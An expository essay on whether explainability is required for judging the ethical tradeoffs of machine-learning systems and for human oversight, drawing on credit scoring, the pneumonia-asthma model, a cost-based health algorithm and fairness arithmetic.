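# Explainability as a precondition for judging ethical tradeoffs and for human oversight of unforeseen situations

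## What the two claims say and the premise they share

Explainability, in artificial intelligence, is the degree to which people can get true and understandable reasons why a system produces its outputs. The subject grew with the spread of machine learning, a way of building software in which a program derives rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks, hospitals, courts and employers now use such systems, and nobody can say how some of the most accurate ones reach their results. According to many researchers, ethics guidelines and laws, people must be able to explain a system before they can judge the ethical tradeoffs it makes or step in when something happens that its designers did not foresee. Critics answer that thorough testing or careful measurement of results can serve the same purposes.

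### Why a readable calculation can still be opaque

A neural network, the kind of model most current AI systems use, is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The input, such as a photograph or a loan application, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A training program sets the weights, rather than a programmer choosing them. It compares the network's output with the correct answer for each example, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can inspect every multiplication.

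Inspecting a neural network's calculations reveals very little about why it produced a given output. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned weights and uses about 10 billion operations to classify one image. A person doing one operation a second would need more than three hundred years to repeat those operations, and would get the same label without learning the reason for it.

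A network's size is only part of what makes it hard to understand. Each weight in a simple credit score applies to something with a name, such as the number of late payments, but most weights in a network apply to intermediate quantities that training produced and nobody named. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says that it designs the rules for training its models but not the behaviours that emerge, and that the result is "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

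A system is opaque when nobody can say why it gave one output rather than another, even with full access to its calculations. Opacity differs from secrecy, which a company can end by publishing its files. Gilpin and colleagues observe that a list of every operation and parameter would be a perfectly complete explanation of a network, but people could not understand it. They therefore rate explanations on both completeness and interpretability. An explanation is more complete the more situations it lets people anticipate, and more interpretable the better a given audience can follow it. Improving one usually reduces the other.

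### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and the applicant asks why. The bank can answer in several ways that people often confuse with one another.

A bank that refuses a woman a loan could tell her that its model estimates the chance of default within two years, that it learned from a decade of the bank's own loans, and that it gets about one applicant in nine wrong. This is transparency, which means openness about a system's purpose, data, objective and measured performance. It tells her a good deal about the model but doesn't explain why she was refused.

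An explanation would give her the reason the model produced this output, in terms that she can understand and that are true of the model. "You missed two payments last year, and with a clean record the model would have approved you" would be enough if the missed payments really caused the rejection.

How the bank arrives at such a sentence depends on the model. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. If the bank uses a scorecard with eight lines, each adding or subtracting points, the applicant can work out her own score and see which line led to the rejection. Some real credit scoring comes close to this. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight, and that FICO cites interpretability as a reason.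 But a model's type doesn't guarantee that people can understand it. A list of rules can be too long to follow, or a decision tree too deep, and Lipton suggests that a compact neural network could be easier to follow than either. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) made the same point in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a tutorial for researchers, with three decision trees of increasing size. The audience had to trace one input through each tree, and at the largest was asked whether they could explain its overall logic.

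If the bank uses a large neural network, it has to produce its account after the output, either with a separate method or by prompting the model for one. This is called a post-hoc explanation. One common form is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output, such as debt ratio −0.4, late payments −0.3 and income +0.2. The eight-line card was the model itself. These numbers look much like the card to the applicant, but they come from a separate method that describes the model, so their faithfulness, meaning whether they match what actually caused the refusal, has to be checked separately.

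A justification gives reasons why a decision is right, not why it came about. The bank might argue that refusing people with heavy debts protects them from loans they cannot repay. That could be a good argument even if the model never used her debts and turned her down because of her postcode. The postcode would then explain the decision without justifying it. Gilpin and colleagues draw the same line between "why" questions and "why-should" questions.

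Some of these distinctions came before the Court of Justice of the European Union after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. An automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), EU data protection law entitles the customer to a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied", clear enough to show which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet that standard, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may. According to *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, even a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure falls short. So disclosing a calculation that nobody can follow does not count as an explanation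 in law, and the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible account unconnected with the model.

The answer that the court suggests concerns one person's result. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls this kind of understanding local and gives a rejected loan application as an example. (The paper uses "interpretability" for roughly what explainability means here.) Global understanding means knowing which patterns a model follows in general. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs local understanding, and a regulator looking for discrimination needs global understanding. "Your credit history is only fourteen months long" may be a true account of one refusal without showing that the model marks down nearly everyone who has recently moved to the country. Similarly, a true list of the model's general tendencies doesn't show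 which of them decided a particular applicant's case. Doshi-Velez and Kim also point out that someone at a bedside or running an industrial plant must understand an explanation quickly, while someone checking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it.

### The two claims and the strength of "precondition"

The tradeoff claim is that explainability is a precondition for judging the ethical tradeoffs a system makes. For example, a lender's model rejects some applicants who would have repaid their loans. The model in effect determines how many of these applicants are rejected for each default avoided, and how the mistaken rejections are distributed across groups. According to the tradeoff claim, nobody can tell whether this tradeoff is acceptable without knowing why the model makes the decisions it does.

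The oversight claim is that explainability is a precondition for human oversight of situations the designers did not foresee. Human oversight means that a person, the overseer, monitors a system in use and can judge its outputs and intervene. For example, after a flood, a government might let every borrower in the region skip three payments. The bank's model, whose training data included nothing similar, might treat the skipped payments as missed ones. An overseer who sees only a rise in refusals has to guess whether borrowers in the region have become riskier or the model is wrong.

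One claim could be true and the other false, because they have different requirements. Judging a tradeoff mostly requires examining global patterns, and a committee can take weeks to do it. Overseeing a system in an unforeseen situation often requires assessing single outputs, and the overseer may have only minutes.

The strength of each claim depends on what "precondition" means. In the strictest sense, it means that nobody can judge the tradeoff or oversee the situation at all without an explanation. In principle, one clear case of someone doing so by other means would refute a claim this strong.

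Writers may instead mean that explanation is an enabling condition. An explanation then enables a person to judge or intervene, but something else might too, such as a record of outcomes for each group of applicants or a good set of tests. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Josh Cowls describe explicability as the principle that enables the other principles of AI ethics, which leaves room for substitutes. Evidence that people with explanations judge no better than people without them would refute an enabling claim, but the existence of a substitute would not.

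On the mildest reading, explainability is a weighty reason in favour of a system, but other reasons can outweigh it. A hospital could accept this and still choose an opaque model over a readable one if the opaque model saved enough additional lives. Lipton warns of this sort of conflict when he says that the short-term goal of building trust with doctors through readable models might clash with the longer-term goal of better health care. A law that forbids unexplained systems outright needs a reading close to strict necessity to justify it, whereas a purchasing guideline that gives extra credit for explainability can rest on the mildest reading.

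### The argument from incompleteness

Both claims rest on an argument that Doshi-Velez and Kim made in 2017. The argument is about incompleteness, a gap that nobody can quantify between what a system optimises and what people want from it. Its steps are as follows.

1. Developers train a machine-learning system to do well on some quantity, and they evaluate it by quantities too.
2. In many uses people also want things that nobody has managed to turn into a quantity, such as safety in all traffic or freedom from every kind of discrimination.
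3. A system can therefore score well on every available measure and still fail people in these respects, and more optimisation and more scoring of the same kind will not bring the failure to light.
4. If people can see the system's reasoning, they can check whether it is sound by the standards they could not measure.
5. Where there is such a gap, then, people have a need for explanations.

The argument depends on distinguishing incompleteness from uncertainty, which are easy to confuse. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of estimating a missile's location from several sensors. The estimate is uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. Small data sets and poor sensors cause this kind of uncertainty, which statisticians can express as variance. Incompleteness instead produces a bias of unknown size. In the bank's case, uncertainty would be not knowing whether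 8 or 12 per cent of applicants like this one default, and more loan records would narrow the range. But if the objective left out the bank's idea of fair treatment, even ten times as many records would not narrow the gap. Kim and Doshi-Velez also said in their tutorial that more data or a cleverer algorithm will not help with incompleteness.

They describe five scenarios in which such gaps arise. Safety is the closest to the oversight claim because it involves situations the designers did not foresee. Engineers can almost never fully test a system that performs a complex task, because nobody can list every situation in which it might fail, and checking all possible inputs would take too much computing.

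In the ethics scenario, people's notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode, as when a lender wants a "fair" classifier for loan approval but cannot say in code what that means. Even if the lender encodes protection for particular groups, there may be biases that nobody anticipated. The paper's example is word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent the meanings of words. Their gender bias was unintended. It came from patterns in the text used to build them, and researchers noticed it only afterwards.

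Multi-objective tradeoffs, the scenario nearest to the tradeoff claim, stretch the definition somewhat. Two aims can both be well specified and still compete, as privacy does with prediction quality or with non-discrimination. The gap is that nobody fully knows how a gain in one affects the other, and Doshi-Velez and Kim say that people may have to decide case by case. The tutorial gives the example of drugs for depression. Several drugs may treat the illness, each with its own side effects, and the accuracy score of a drug-recommending system doesn't show which side effects a patient is willing to risk.

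The remaining scenarios involve science and mismatched objectives. In science, researchers want knowledge but can't fully define it, so they ask for explanations they can turn into knowledge. When objectives are mismatched, the system optimises a proxy for the real goal. For example, a clinical system may control cholesterol very well in theory because it ignores whether patients will keep taking the pills.

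Doshi-Velez and Kim think a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if its problem has been studied and validated so well in real use that people trust the results, even though they are imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, software that sorts mail by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance. A collision avoidance failure can kill hundreds of people, so that system must be exempt because of its validation record. On this argument, a long enough record can remove the need for explanation even where lives depend on the system. The tutorial adds a case in which explanation does harm because people use it to game the system. Lipton describes how borrowers can do this with credit scoring. A borrower who gets a higher credit limit by asking for one, and spends no more than before, improves their debt ratio and therefore their score without becoming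 more likely to repay.

Lipton reached a similar diagnosis a year earlier by asking why people want models to be interpretable. The usual way to score a model is to compare its predictions with the correct answers for a test set, a batch of examples held back from training. This works whether or not the model is readable, so people who still ask for an interpretation must want something that predictions and correct answers do not capture. He concludes that the demand arises from a mismatch between test-set performance and the real consequences of using the model. In his example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm that serves productivity, ethics and the law, but can usually optimise directly only for productivity.

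His account adds a problem that the five scenarios cover only briefly. People may use a model in conditions that differ from those that produced its data, and sometimes using the model causes the difference. A score that was accurate when tested can become wrong because somebody acted on it. He also concedes more to the critics than many defenders of explainability do. If trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, he writes, then a sufficiently accurate model should be trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose.

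### The model that learned asthma was good for pneumonia patients

The standard example is a hospital project from the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes it, drawing on the records and on one author's part in the project. Researchers from several institutions trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

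The team also tested a program that learned plain if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The data did support the rule. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than among pneumonia patients in general. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) adds that, according to doctors, people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. The records included asthma and survival but did not identify any of these causes, so the models linked asthma with survival.

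If the model had been used to decide admissions, as the team intended, its low-risk rating for asthmatics could have sent them home without the care that had produced their good outcomes. Testing would not have revealed the danger, because patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so the dangerous pattern counted as a correct prediction. Whether the pattern belongs in the model depends on how the model is used. Caruana gives the example of an insurer who wants to know how many patients will survive in order to set prices and reserves, and who should keep the asthma pattern because it makes the forecast more accurate.

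The team decided not to use the neural network. They could have fixed the asthma problem in ways such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or dropping that input, but they worried about what else the network had learned, which they had no way of knowing. If pregnant women also received especially quick treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team went ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression, and accepted the lower accuracy. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one weight by hand from negative to positive or zero.

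Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients, 46 facts about each, and a death rate of about 11 per cent. They used a newer kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It computes a risk score as a sum:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve that shows how much one fact about the patient adds to or takes from the risk, and each g is a coloured map that does the same for a pair of facts. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the sum, or score, into a probability of death, so a score of 0 means an even chance, and each extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. The 56 curves and maps are the entire model, and a doctor can look through all of them. Making the model readable did not reduce accuracy on this data set. The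 model reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 for random forests, a strong method whose results people cannot read, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

The asthma curve again showed a lower risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which the 1990s team had missed. Caruana and his colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, the cause was earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana names heart disease as a further case. The old rule-learning program had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had thought to ask about them. He believes the neural network had learned those patterns too, but nobody could inspect it to confirm this. The curves also revealed that heart rate was recorded as zero for 91 per cent of patients and between 40 and 120 for none, apparently because staff had entered every normal reading as zero.

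However, reading the model was not enough, because judging the asthma rule took knowledge that the rule did not contain. Caruana is right that nobody needs a medical background to question the rule, but the questioner does need to know that asthma makes breathing harder. The team then took the rule to the doctors, who knew how their hospitals treated asthmatics and could explain why the pattern was probably real. Somebody also had to know that the model would be used to decide admissions, not insurance premiums.

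Readers who lack such knowledge can see the same model's patterns but cannot explain them. Its age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of training. Caruana and colleagues cannot say which explanations are correct. They stress that their model accurately explains its own predictions, but that these predictions rest on correlation and so do not by themselves explain the disease.

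The team might also have caught the asthma pattern without reading any model, by entering the same patient into the neural network twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predictions. But someone would think to run that test only if they already suspected asthma, and running it routinely on all 46 inputs would itself be a simple form of post-hoc explanation. The readable rule was useful because it showed the team a pattern that nobody had thought to look for.

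### A limit in the original argument

Doshi-Velez and Kim write of a "need" for interpretability and ask when explanation is "necessary", but they conclude more modestly that when a problem is incompletely stated, explanations are "one of ways" to make the effects of the gaps visible. Seeing those effects does not close the gaps, and the tutorial states explicitly that interpretability is not safety, though it can help expose safety issues.

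Kim and Doshi-Velez themselves say that people may no longer need to explain a system to check a criterion once they have formalised that criterion. Their examples are privacy and fairness, where researchers have formally defined parts of what they care about and rigorous work has followed without any need for interpretability. The need for explanation then shrinks as measurement improves, at different speeds in different fields.

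Of the three readings of "precondition", the argument from incompleteness supports an enabling condition and, in many settings, a weighty reason. It does not establish strict necessity, which would require the further premise that only an explanation could have revealed the gap in question. The pneumonia project shows how hard that premise is to establish, because a doctor who asked, before anyone trained a model, how asthmatics had been treated would have found the same flaw in the data. Anyone who defends either claim as a strict necessity has to rule out such alternatives for each use.

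## Whether ethical tradeoffs can be judged without an explanation

The tradeoff claim, that nobody can judge the ethical tradeoffs a system makes without an explanation of it, rests on three premises.

1. To judge a tradeoff, people have to know what the system gives up, what it gains in return and who bears the cost.
2. When a system learns from data, nobody writes this exchange down.
3. Only an explanation of the system can reveal it.

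Nearly everyone agrees that judging a tradeoff requires knowing its terms, but whether those terms are written down depends on the tradeoff. A lending model usually outputs a probability of default, and the bank chooses the threshold above which it refuses a loan. Suppose the threshold is 20 per cent. If the model's probabilities are accurate, four of every five applicants at the threshold would repay, so by refusing them the bank loses four good customers for each default it prevents. Anyone who knows the threshold can work this out and object to it, even if the model is opaque.

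Training also produces other tradeoffs that nobody chose. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a law school that has agreed to consider only college grades and an admission test but does not know how best to combine them, and could leave that to machine learning. If the school trains a simple weighted sum, a × grades + b × test, one extra grade point makes up for a/b points on the test, and this rate is the same for every applicant. In a neural network with the same two inputs, a grade point might make up for ten test points for one applicant and two for another, and the rate is not stored as a number. The dispute is about whether an explanation is the only way to reveal tradeoffs like these.

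### Explicability as an enabling principle

The best-known form of the tradeoff claim comes from *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019), which compared six prominent sets of AI principles, containing 47 principles in all. Most of the 47 matched the four principles commonly used in medical ethics: doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (non-maleficence), respecting people's power to decide for themselves (autonomy) and justice. All six sets also included a principle that is not among those four, under labels such as transparency or intelligibility. Floridi and Cowls call it explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

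They say that explicability enables the other four principles. For AI to do good and avoid harm, people must be able to understand what good or harm it is doing to society, and how. To protect their autonomy, people must know how AI would act in their place when they decide whether to hand it a decision. Justice requires knowing whom to hold accountable for a serious bad outcome, which requires an adequate understanding of why it happened.

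These reasons require different kinds of knowledge. A health service can learn much about a system's benefits and harms by counting recoveries and deaths. Someone deciding whether to delegate needs to know how the system would behave, and a trial on past cases can show that. Only the reason given for justice concerns why an outcome arose, and even there a legislature can make the hospital accountable for harm without waiting for an explanation of the model.

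Some bioethicists object that explicability is not a separate principle. Doctors already have to give patients an explanation they can understand, because consent depends on it. They also have to prevent harm, and justice entitles patients to contest a decision on equal terms. On this view, people need explicability to satisfy the four principles, and adding it as a fifth only complicates the list.

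A 2023 defence of the principle for medical AI replies that critics assume a principle must be a norm of the most general kind. In the original four-principle approach, principles were mid-level norms that let people who disagreed about moral theory agree on what to do in practice, and an enabling principle can be one too. Bioethics already has a candidate in the mutuality principle, which tells people to arrange matters so that the basic values strengthen one another. That principle is about the other four but does not follow from them. The defence also responds to the complaint that doctors' reasoning is often as inaccessible as a model's. It argues that a profession's norms and training can explain a doctor's decision even when the doctor cannot, whereas nothing comparable can explain a model's output.

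The weakest step in this defence is the claim that, under every plausible moral theory, it is reckless to use tools one knows one cannot understand. Critics of the tradeoff claim dispute this, at least for tools with well-measured effects. But both sides treat explicability as a means, so the label matters less than whether other means can serve the same end.

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI calls the transparency and explainability of AI systems "often essential preconditions" for respecting human rights and ethical principles. "Often" allows for exceptions, and the text adds that the right level of transparency and explainability depends on context and impact, because they may conflict with privacy, safety or security. It asks for a meaningful explanation with each decision when the effect on a person is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. Because it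 names transparency and explainability together, it does not support the stronger view that openness about data and objectives could never be enough. Where it discusses tensions between values, it asks for a case-by-case assessment, proportionality and consultation with those concerned, but does not mention explanation.

### A conflict that arithmetic reveals

One well-known ethical tradeoff in machine learning can be seen without looking inside a model. Suppose a bank tests a new score on 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 in each of two groups. The bank already knows who defaulted. The score flags the people predicted to default.

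| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 500 | 250 |
| Repaid | 500 | 750 |
| Flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged and defaulted | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged but repaid | 200 | 100 |
| Defaulted but not flagged | 200 | 100 |

The score treats the groups alike by two reasonable standards. In each group, 60 per cent of the people it flags go on to default, and it misses 40 per cent of the defaulters. But it also flags 200 of the 500 people in Group A who repay (40 per cent) and 100 of the 750 in Group B (13.3 per cent). If the bank refuses everyone with a flag, a reliable borrower from Group A is three times as likely to be turned away as one from Group B.

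No adjustment to the model can remove this difference while keeping the other two rates equal, and the reason follows from the definitions. Let N be the size of a group, p the share of it that defaults (the base rate), m the share of defaulters that the score misses, and v the share of flagged people who default (the precision). Then

defaulters flagged = N × p × (1 − m)

everyone flagged = N × p × (1 − m) / v

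repayers flagged = N × p × (1 − m) × (1 − v) / v

The group contains N × (1 − p) repayers. Dividing by that number gives the false positive rate, the share of repayers whom the score flags:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

For Group A this is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.40, and for Group B it is 1/3 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.133. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova drew attention to this identity in 2017. If two groups have different base rates and an imperfect score has the same precision and the same miss rate in both, its false positive rates must differ. This is true whether the flags come from an eight-line scorecard, a neural network or a loan officer, because the formula doesn't depend on how they are produced.

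The formula also shows what the bank would have to accept to equalise the two groups' false positive rates. To bring Group A's rate down to 13.3 per cent at the same precision, the bank would have to catch only 100 of the group's 500 defaulters. It would then refuse 133 fewer reliable borrowers but lend to 200 more people who default. It could instead raise Group B's rate to 40 per cent by wrongly flagging another 200 of that group's members, which would help nobody in Group A. If it wants to meet the lower rate and still catch 300 defaulters in Group A, 82 per cent of the people it flags there would have to be actual defaulters, which probably means collecting better information about those applicants. A board can learn from these figures what it would give up, what it would gain and who would be worse off, without anyone explaining the model to it. It can't learn from them why so many more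 people in Group A default, or which kind of error is worse.

### The health algorithm that predicted costs

Those borrowers are invented, but researchers have found a similar tradeoff in a system that affected millions of people. American health systems use commercial algorithms to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one, which gives each patient a risk score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the programme automatically identifies patients at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment, while doctors help decide about those from the 55th to the 96th.

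If the score measures need, Black and White patients with the same score should be about equally sick. The researchers compared their health at each level of the score and found that Black patients were considerably sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had on average 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who receive the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

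The bias arose because the developers had designed the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's future care. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because Black patients have less access to care, so an accurate forecast of cost understates their need. Cost can still seem a reasonable stand-in for illness, and it works well by some measures of accuracy. When the researchers changed what the algorithm predicted, the bias fell by 84 per cent, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

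The finding did not depend on the algorithm's internal workings. In Middlebury's *Replication Study*, a college exercise, students reproduce the paper's main graph using only each patient's risk score, race and number of chronic illnesses. An explanation of one patient's score might even have misled people. It could have listed earlier treatment and earlier bills, which are sensible predictors of cost, without showing whether cost was the right thing to predict.

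This case does not show that outcome data alone are enough. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the researchers had the algorithm's predictions, the data and objective used to build it, and detailed records of patients' outcomes. Obermeyer and his colleagues stress that such access is rare. They write that researchers usually have to study commercial algorithms from outside, where they can document a disparity but only guess at the mechanism behind it. Scores and health records showed that sicker Black patients were losing places to healthier White patients, but the team also had to know the algorithm's objective to learn why and what to change.

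A defender of the tradeoff claim could reply that "it predicts cost, not illness" is itself an explanation, since it is true, people can understand it, and it accounts for the pattern. But if knowing the objective counts as having an explanation, then a network of any size is explained once its owner publishes what it was trained to predict. The tradeoff claim would then support only transparency, which the company could have provided here in one sentence, and would give no reason to prefer readable models to opaque ones.

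The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a more general argument, which Pedeferri (2021) summarises in *Against Interpretability*. She argues that people want interpretable systems for the sake of other goals, such as fairness or privacy, and that it is unhelpful to fix on one way of reaching those goals when there may be several. An auditor applying her argument to discrimination would first ask who is worse off because of the system, then choose whatever tools answer that question. In the hospital case, these were a count of chronic illnesses and a look at the objective.

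### What outcome data leave out

The size of a disparity does not show whether its cause is innocent or damning. Babic and his colleagues describe a clinic that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. Whether the rule is justified depends on the reason for the disparity. The White patients may be sicker, in which case the rule is still justified, or the clinic's measure of sickness may miss the disease more often in Black patients, in which case the rule is failing to put the sickest first.

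But an explanation of the clinic's system might not settle the matter either. If the system ranks patients by fever and lung capacity, an accurate explanation would show that, but not whether those measures track the illness equally well in everyone. The clinic could find out by giving a sample of refused patients a better test, which would mean collecting more outcome data to check a particular suspicion. So the objection applies to judging from a disparity figure alone, and much less to careful measurement.

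It is stronger when the suspicion is about the system's use of a particular fact. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss this in a 2020 article included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. In their example, records list each visa applicant's country, religion and type of work, and whether the applicant got the visa. Country influences both religion and the visa decision. The same records could come from an office that penalizes applicants for their religion or from one that ignores religion, and no analysis of the data can show which without further assumptions.

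If the office uses an algorithm, a researcher can submit the same application twice with only the religion changed. Kusner and Loftus recommend similar experiments, such as sending health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a name common in different ethnic groups. They also warn that few features of a person are as easy to swap as a name, so these experiments can underestimate discrimination. Such a test is already a simple form of explanation. The claim that judging a tradeoff requires an explanation is stronger in this case, because the wrong lies in the system's reasons, and the pattern of results isn't enough to determine what those reasons are.

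Measurement also covers only the groups and harms that someone thought to measure. The hospital data recorded race, and the researchers compared patients by race. If the algorithm had undervalued people who live alone, or people whose main complaint was pain, the same method would have missed it unless someone had recorded living arrangements or pain and compared patients on that basis. Auditors also cannot reliably check every combination of characteristics, because the groups become too small. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, so the roughly 100,000 yearly scores in the hospital study would average fewer than a hundred per combination. People who can read a model's rules can notice a problem that they had not thought to test for, as happened with the asthma rule.

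Sometimes the outcomes are missing. A hospital can see how sick a patient is whether or not she entered the programme, but a bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether he would have repaid. Once the bank starts using its score, it therefore stops collecting the data it needs to calculate the false positive rate. It can lend to a random few of the people it would otherwise refuse and accept the losses, or it can rely on old records that may be out of date.

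Finally, group figures are not enough to judge an individual case. Black patients at the 97th percentile are sicker on average, but a particular patient at the 90th can't tell from this whether the cost objective kept her out of the programme or she is healthier than most. She could ask for a prediction of her illness to compare with the prediction of her cost, which would partly answer this without examining the model's internal workings. The average helps a refused borrower even less, because EU law entitles the customer to know which of her own data counted and how.

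### When a conflict between metrics is not a conflict between values

All of this assumes that the tradeoff in the figures is the one that matters morally. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, argues that it often isn't. He starts from a formal account of how tradeoffs arise in a model. Let H be all the models that a developer could choose from, and let L(h) be the prediction error of a model h. Some of these models also meet an extra condition, such as equal error rates across groups or a limit on complexity; call this smaller collection C. Because every model in C is also in H,

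lowest error in C ≥ lowest error in H

An extra condition can therefore lower the best achievable accuracy but never raise it. However, many different models usually come within a small margin of the lowest error, and if one of them meets the condition, the developer loses almost no accuracy. The pneumonia model, which was readable and as accurate as the opaque alternatives, is an example.

Even when making an algorithm fairer does reduce its accuracy, the loss is in predicting whatever target the developers chose. The hospital algorithm's target was spending, which understated illness more for Black patients than for White ones. Someone who took the metrics at face value would have said that making the algorithm fairer to Black patients had to make it less accurate. A better target would have made it both fairer and more accurate at predicting what the hospital cared about. The invented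 bank might have the same problem. If half of the recorded defaults in Group A were payments that the bank had booked wrongly, the two groups would really default at the same rate, and the identity would no longer require their error rates to differ.

Fazelpour's other reasons concern how people use the model. Most of the disputed systems advise an expert, so the quality of the final decision depends on both. A slightly less accurate model can lead to better decisions if doctors can tell when to discount it, and a part that looks unfair on its own can belong to a fair overall process. Effects also change over time. A lender might equalise approval rates by giving loans to people who cannot repay them, and their defaults would then damage their credit records and widen the gap that the policy was meant to close. A short-term loss may also lead to a lasting gain, since research on working groups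 suggests that diversity can at first lower performance in a very uniform team but raise it in a team that is already somewhat diverse.

People who want to judge a system by its measured performance have to defend their measures and track what happens after deployment. For those who insist on explanations of the model, the difficulty is that much of what they need to know lies outside it, including the choice of target, the habits of staff and what later happens to borrowers. Fazelpour thinks giving up some accuracy for interpretability can improve decisions overall. But he regards its value as instrumental, and notes that an interpretable model can fail to deliver what people wanted from it. In one experiment he cites, people lost trust in an algorithm's predictions after seeing that they came from a simple decision tree.

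### Tom's place in the kidney queue

Knowing the terms of a tradeoff, by whatever method, does not settle whether the tradeoff is right. Babic and his colleagues give the example of a patient they call Tom, who wants to know why an automated system for allocating scarce donor kidneys has put him low in the queue. Suppose he receives a perfectly faithful explanation that his rank is due to his age and his chance of surviving surgery. He can accept this explanation and still ask why age should count.

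The answer to that has to come from moral argument. Babic and his colleagues would begin by comparing Tom with the other patients on need, the likelihood that the transplant succeeds, ability to cope with major surgery, and the years of good-quality life each could expect. People may also hold that some things, such as race or religion, should never affect the decision, whatever the consequences. Babic and his colleagues conclude that Tom is owed a justification, not an explanation, and that a reliable system with a good justification deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

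They are right that an explanation does not justify anything, but some of their examples fit poorly with their further view that people can do without one. They imagine a transparent queueing algorithm that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They argue that understanding this algorithm would reduce trust in it. It would, because patients would have read the rule and found it arbitrary. If the system were opaque, somebody would have had to think of comparing outcomes by make and colour of car to find the flaw. The explanation therefore allows a moral judgement that people would almost certainly not have reached from outcome figures alone.

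Some justifications also depend on how a decision was made. Babic and his colleagues describe a queue of 100 in which the first fifty places all go to White patients in their fifties in poor health, and the last fifty to Black patients in their twenties in good health. They allow that one might defend even this order if a coin toss had assigned the places, since a neutral procedure can justify an unequal result. (A fair lottery would produce that split about once in 10²⁹ draws, so the result itself is strong evidence that the places were not assigned by chance.) A ban on using race is also a rule about the procedure. To know whether a system complies, people need at least a list of its inputs, and if other inputs could stand in for race, they also need to know what the system does with them. That takes some kind of explanation, although explanation methods may give different answers about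 how much each of several correlated inputs contributed.

### What different tradeoffs require

How much an explanation adds depends on who or what made the tradeoff. Designers settle some tradeoffs in advance by choosing a threshold, a target or the relative weight of two kinds of error. People can judge these only if the designers disclose the choice and give reasons for it. Fazelpour discusses a proposal by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that auditors should be able to examine the outcome chosen as a proxy for the goal, the inputs and the quantity that training optimises. He adds that auditors should learn how staff use the output, which current documentation rarely covers. Trade secrecy is a bigger obstacle here than opacity. Still, disclosing a choice does not reveal all its consequences. Someone who had known for years that the hospital algorithm predicted costs might not have suspected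 how this affected Black patients until somebody counted the patients' illnesses.

When a model learns a tradeoff in training, disclosure by its designers is not enough, because they do not know what is being traded for what either. An auditor can work this out from outcome figures for the groups and harms on their list, provided that they measure success independently of the model's target and repeat the comparison when conditions change. Patterns that are on nobody's list are hard to find without a view of the model's general behaviour. The claim that judging a tradeoff requires an explanation is most plausible for these patterns, though even here an explanation helps make the judgment possible without being strictly necessary.

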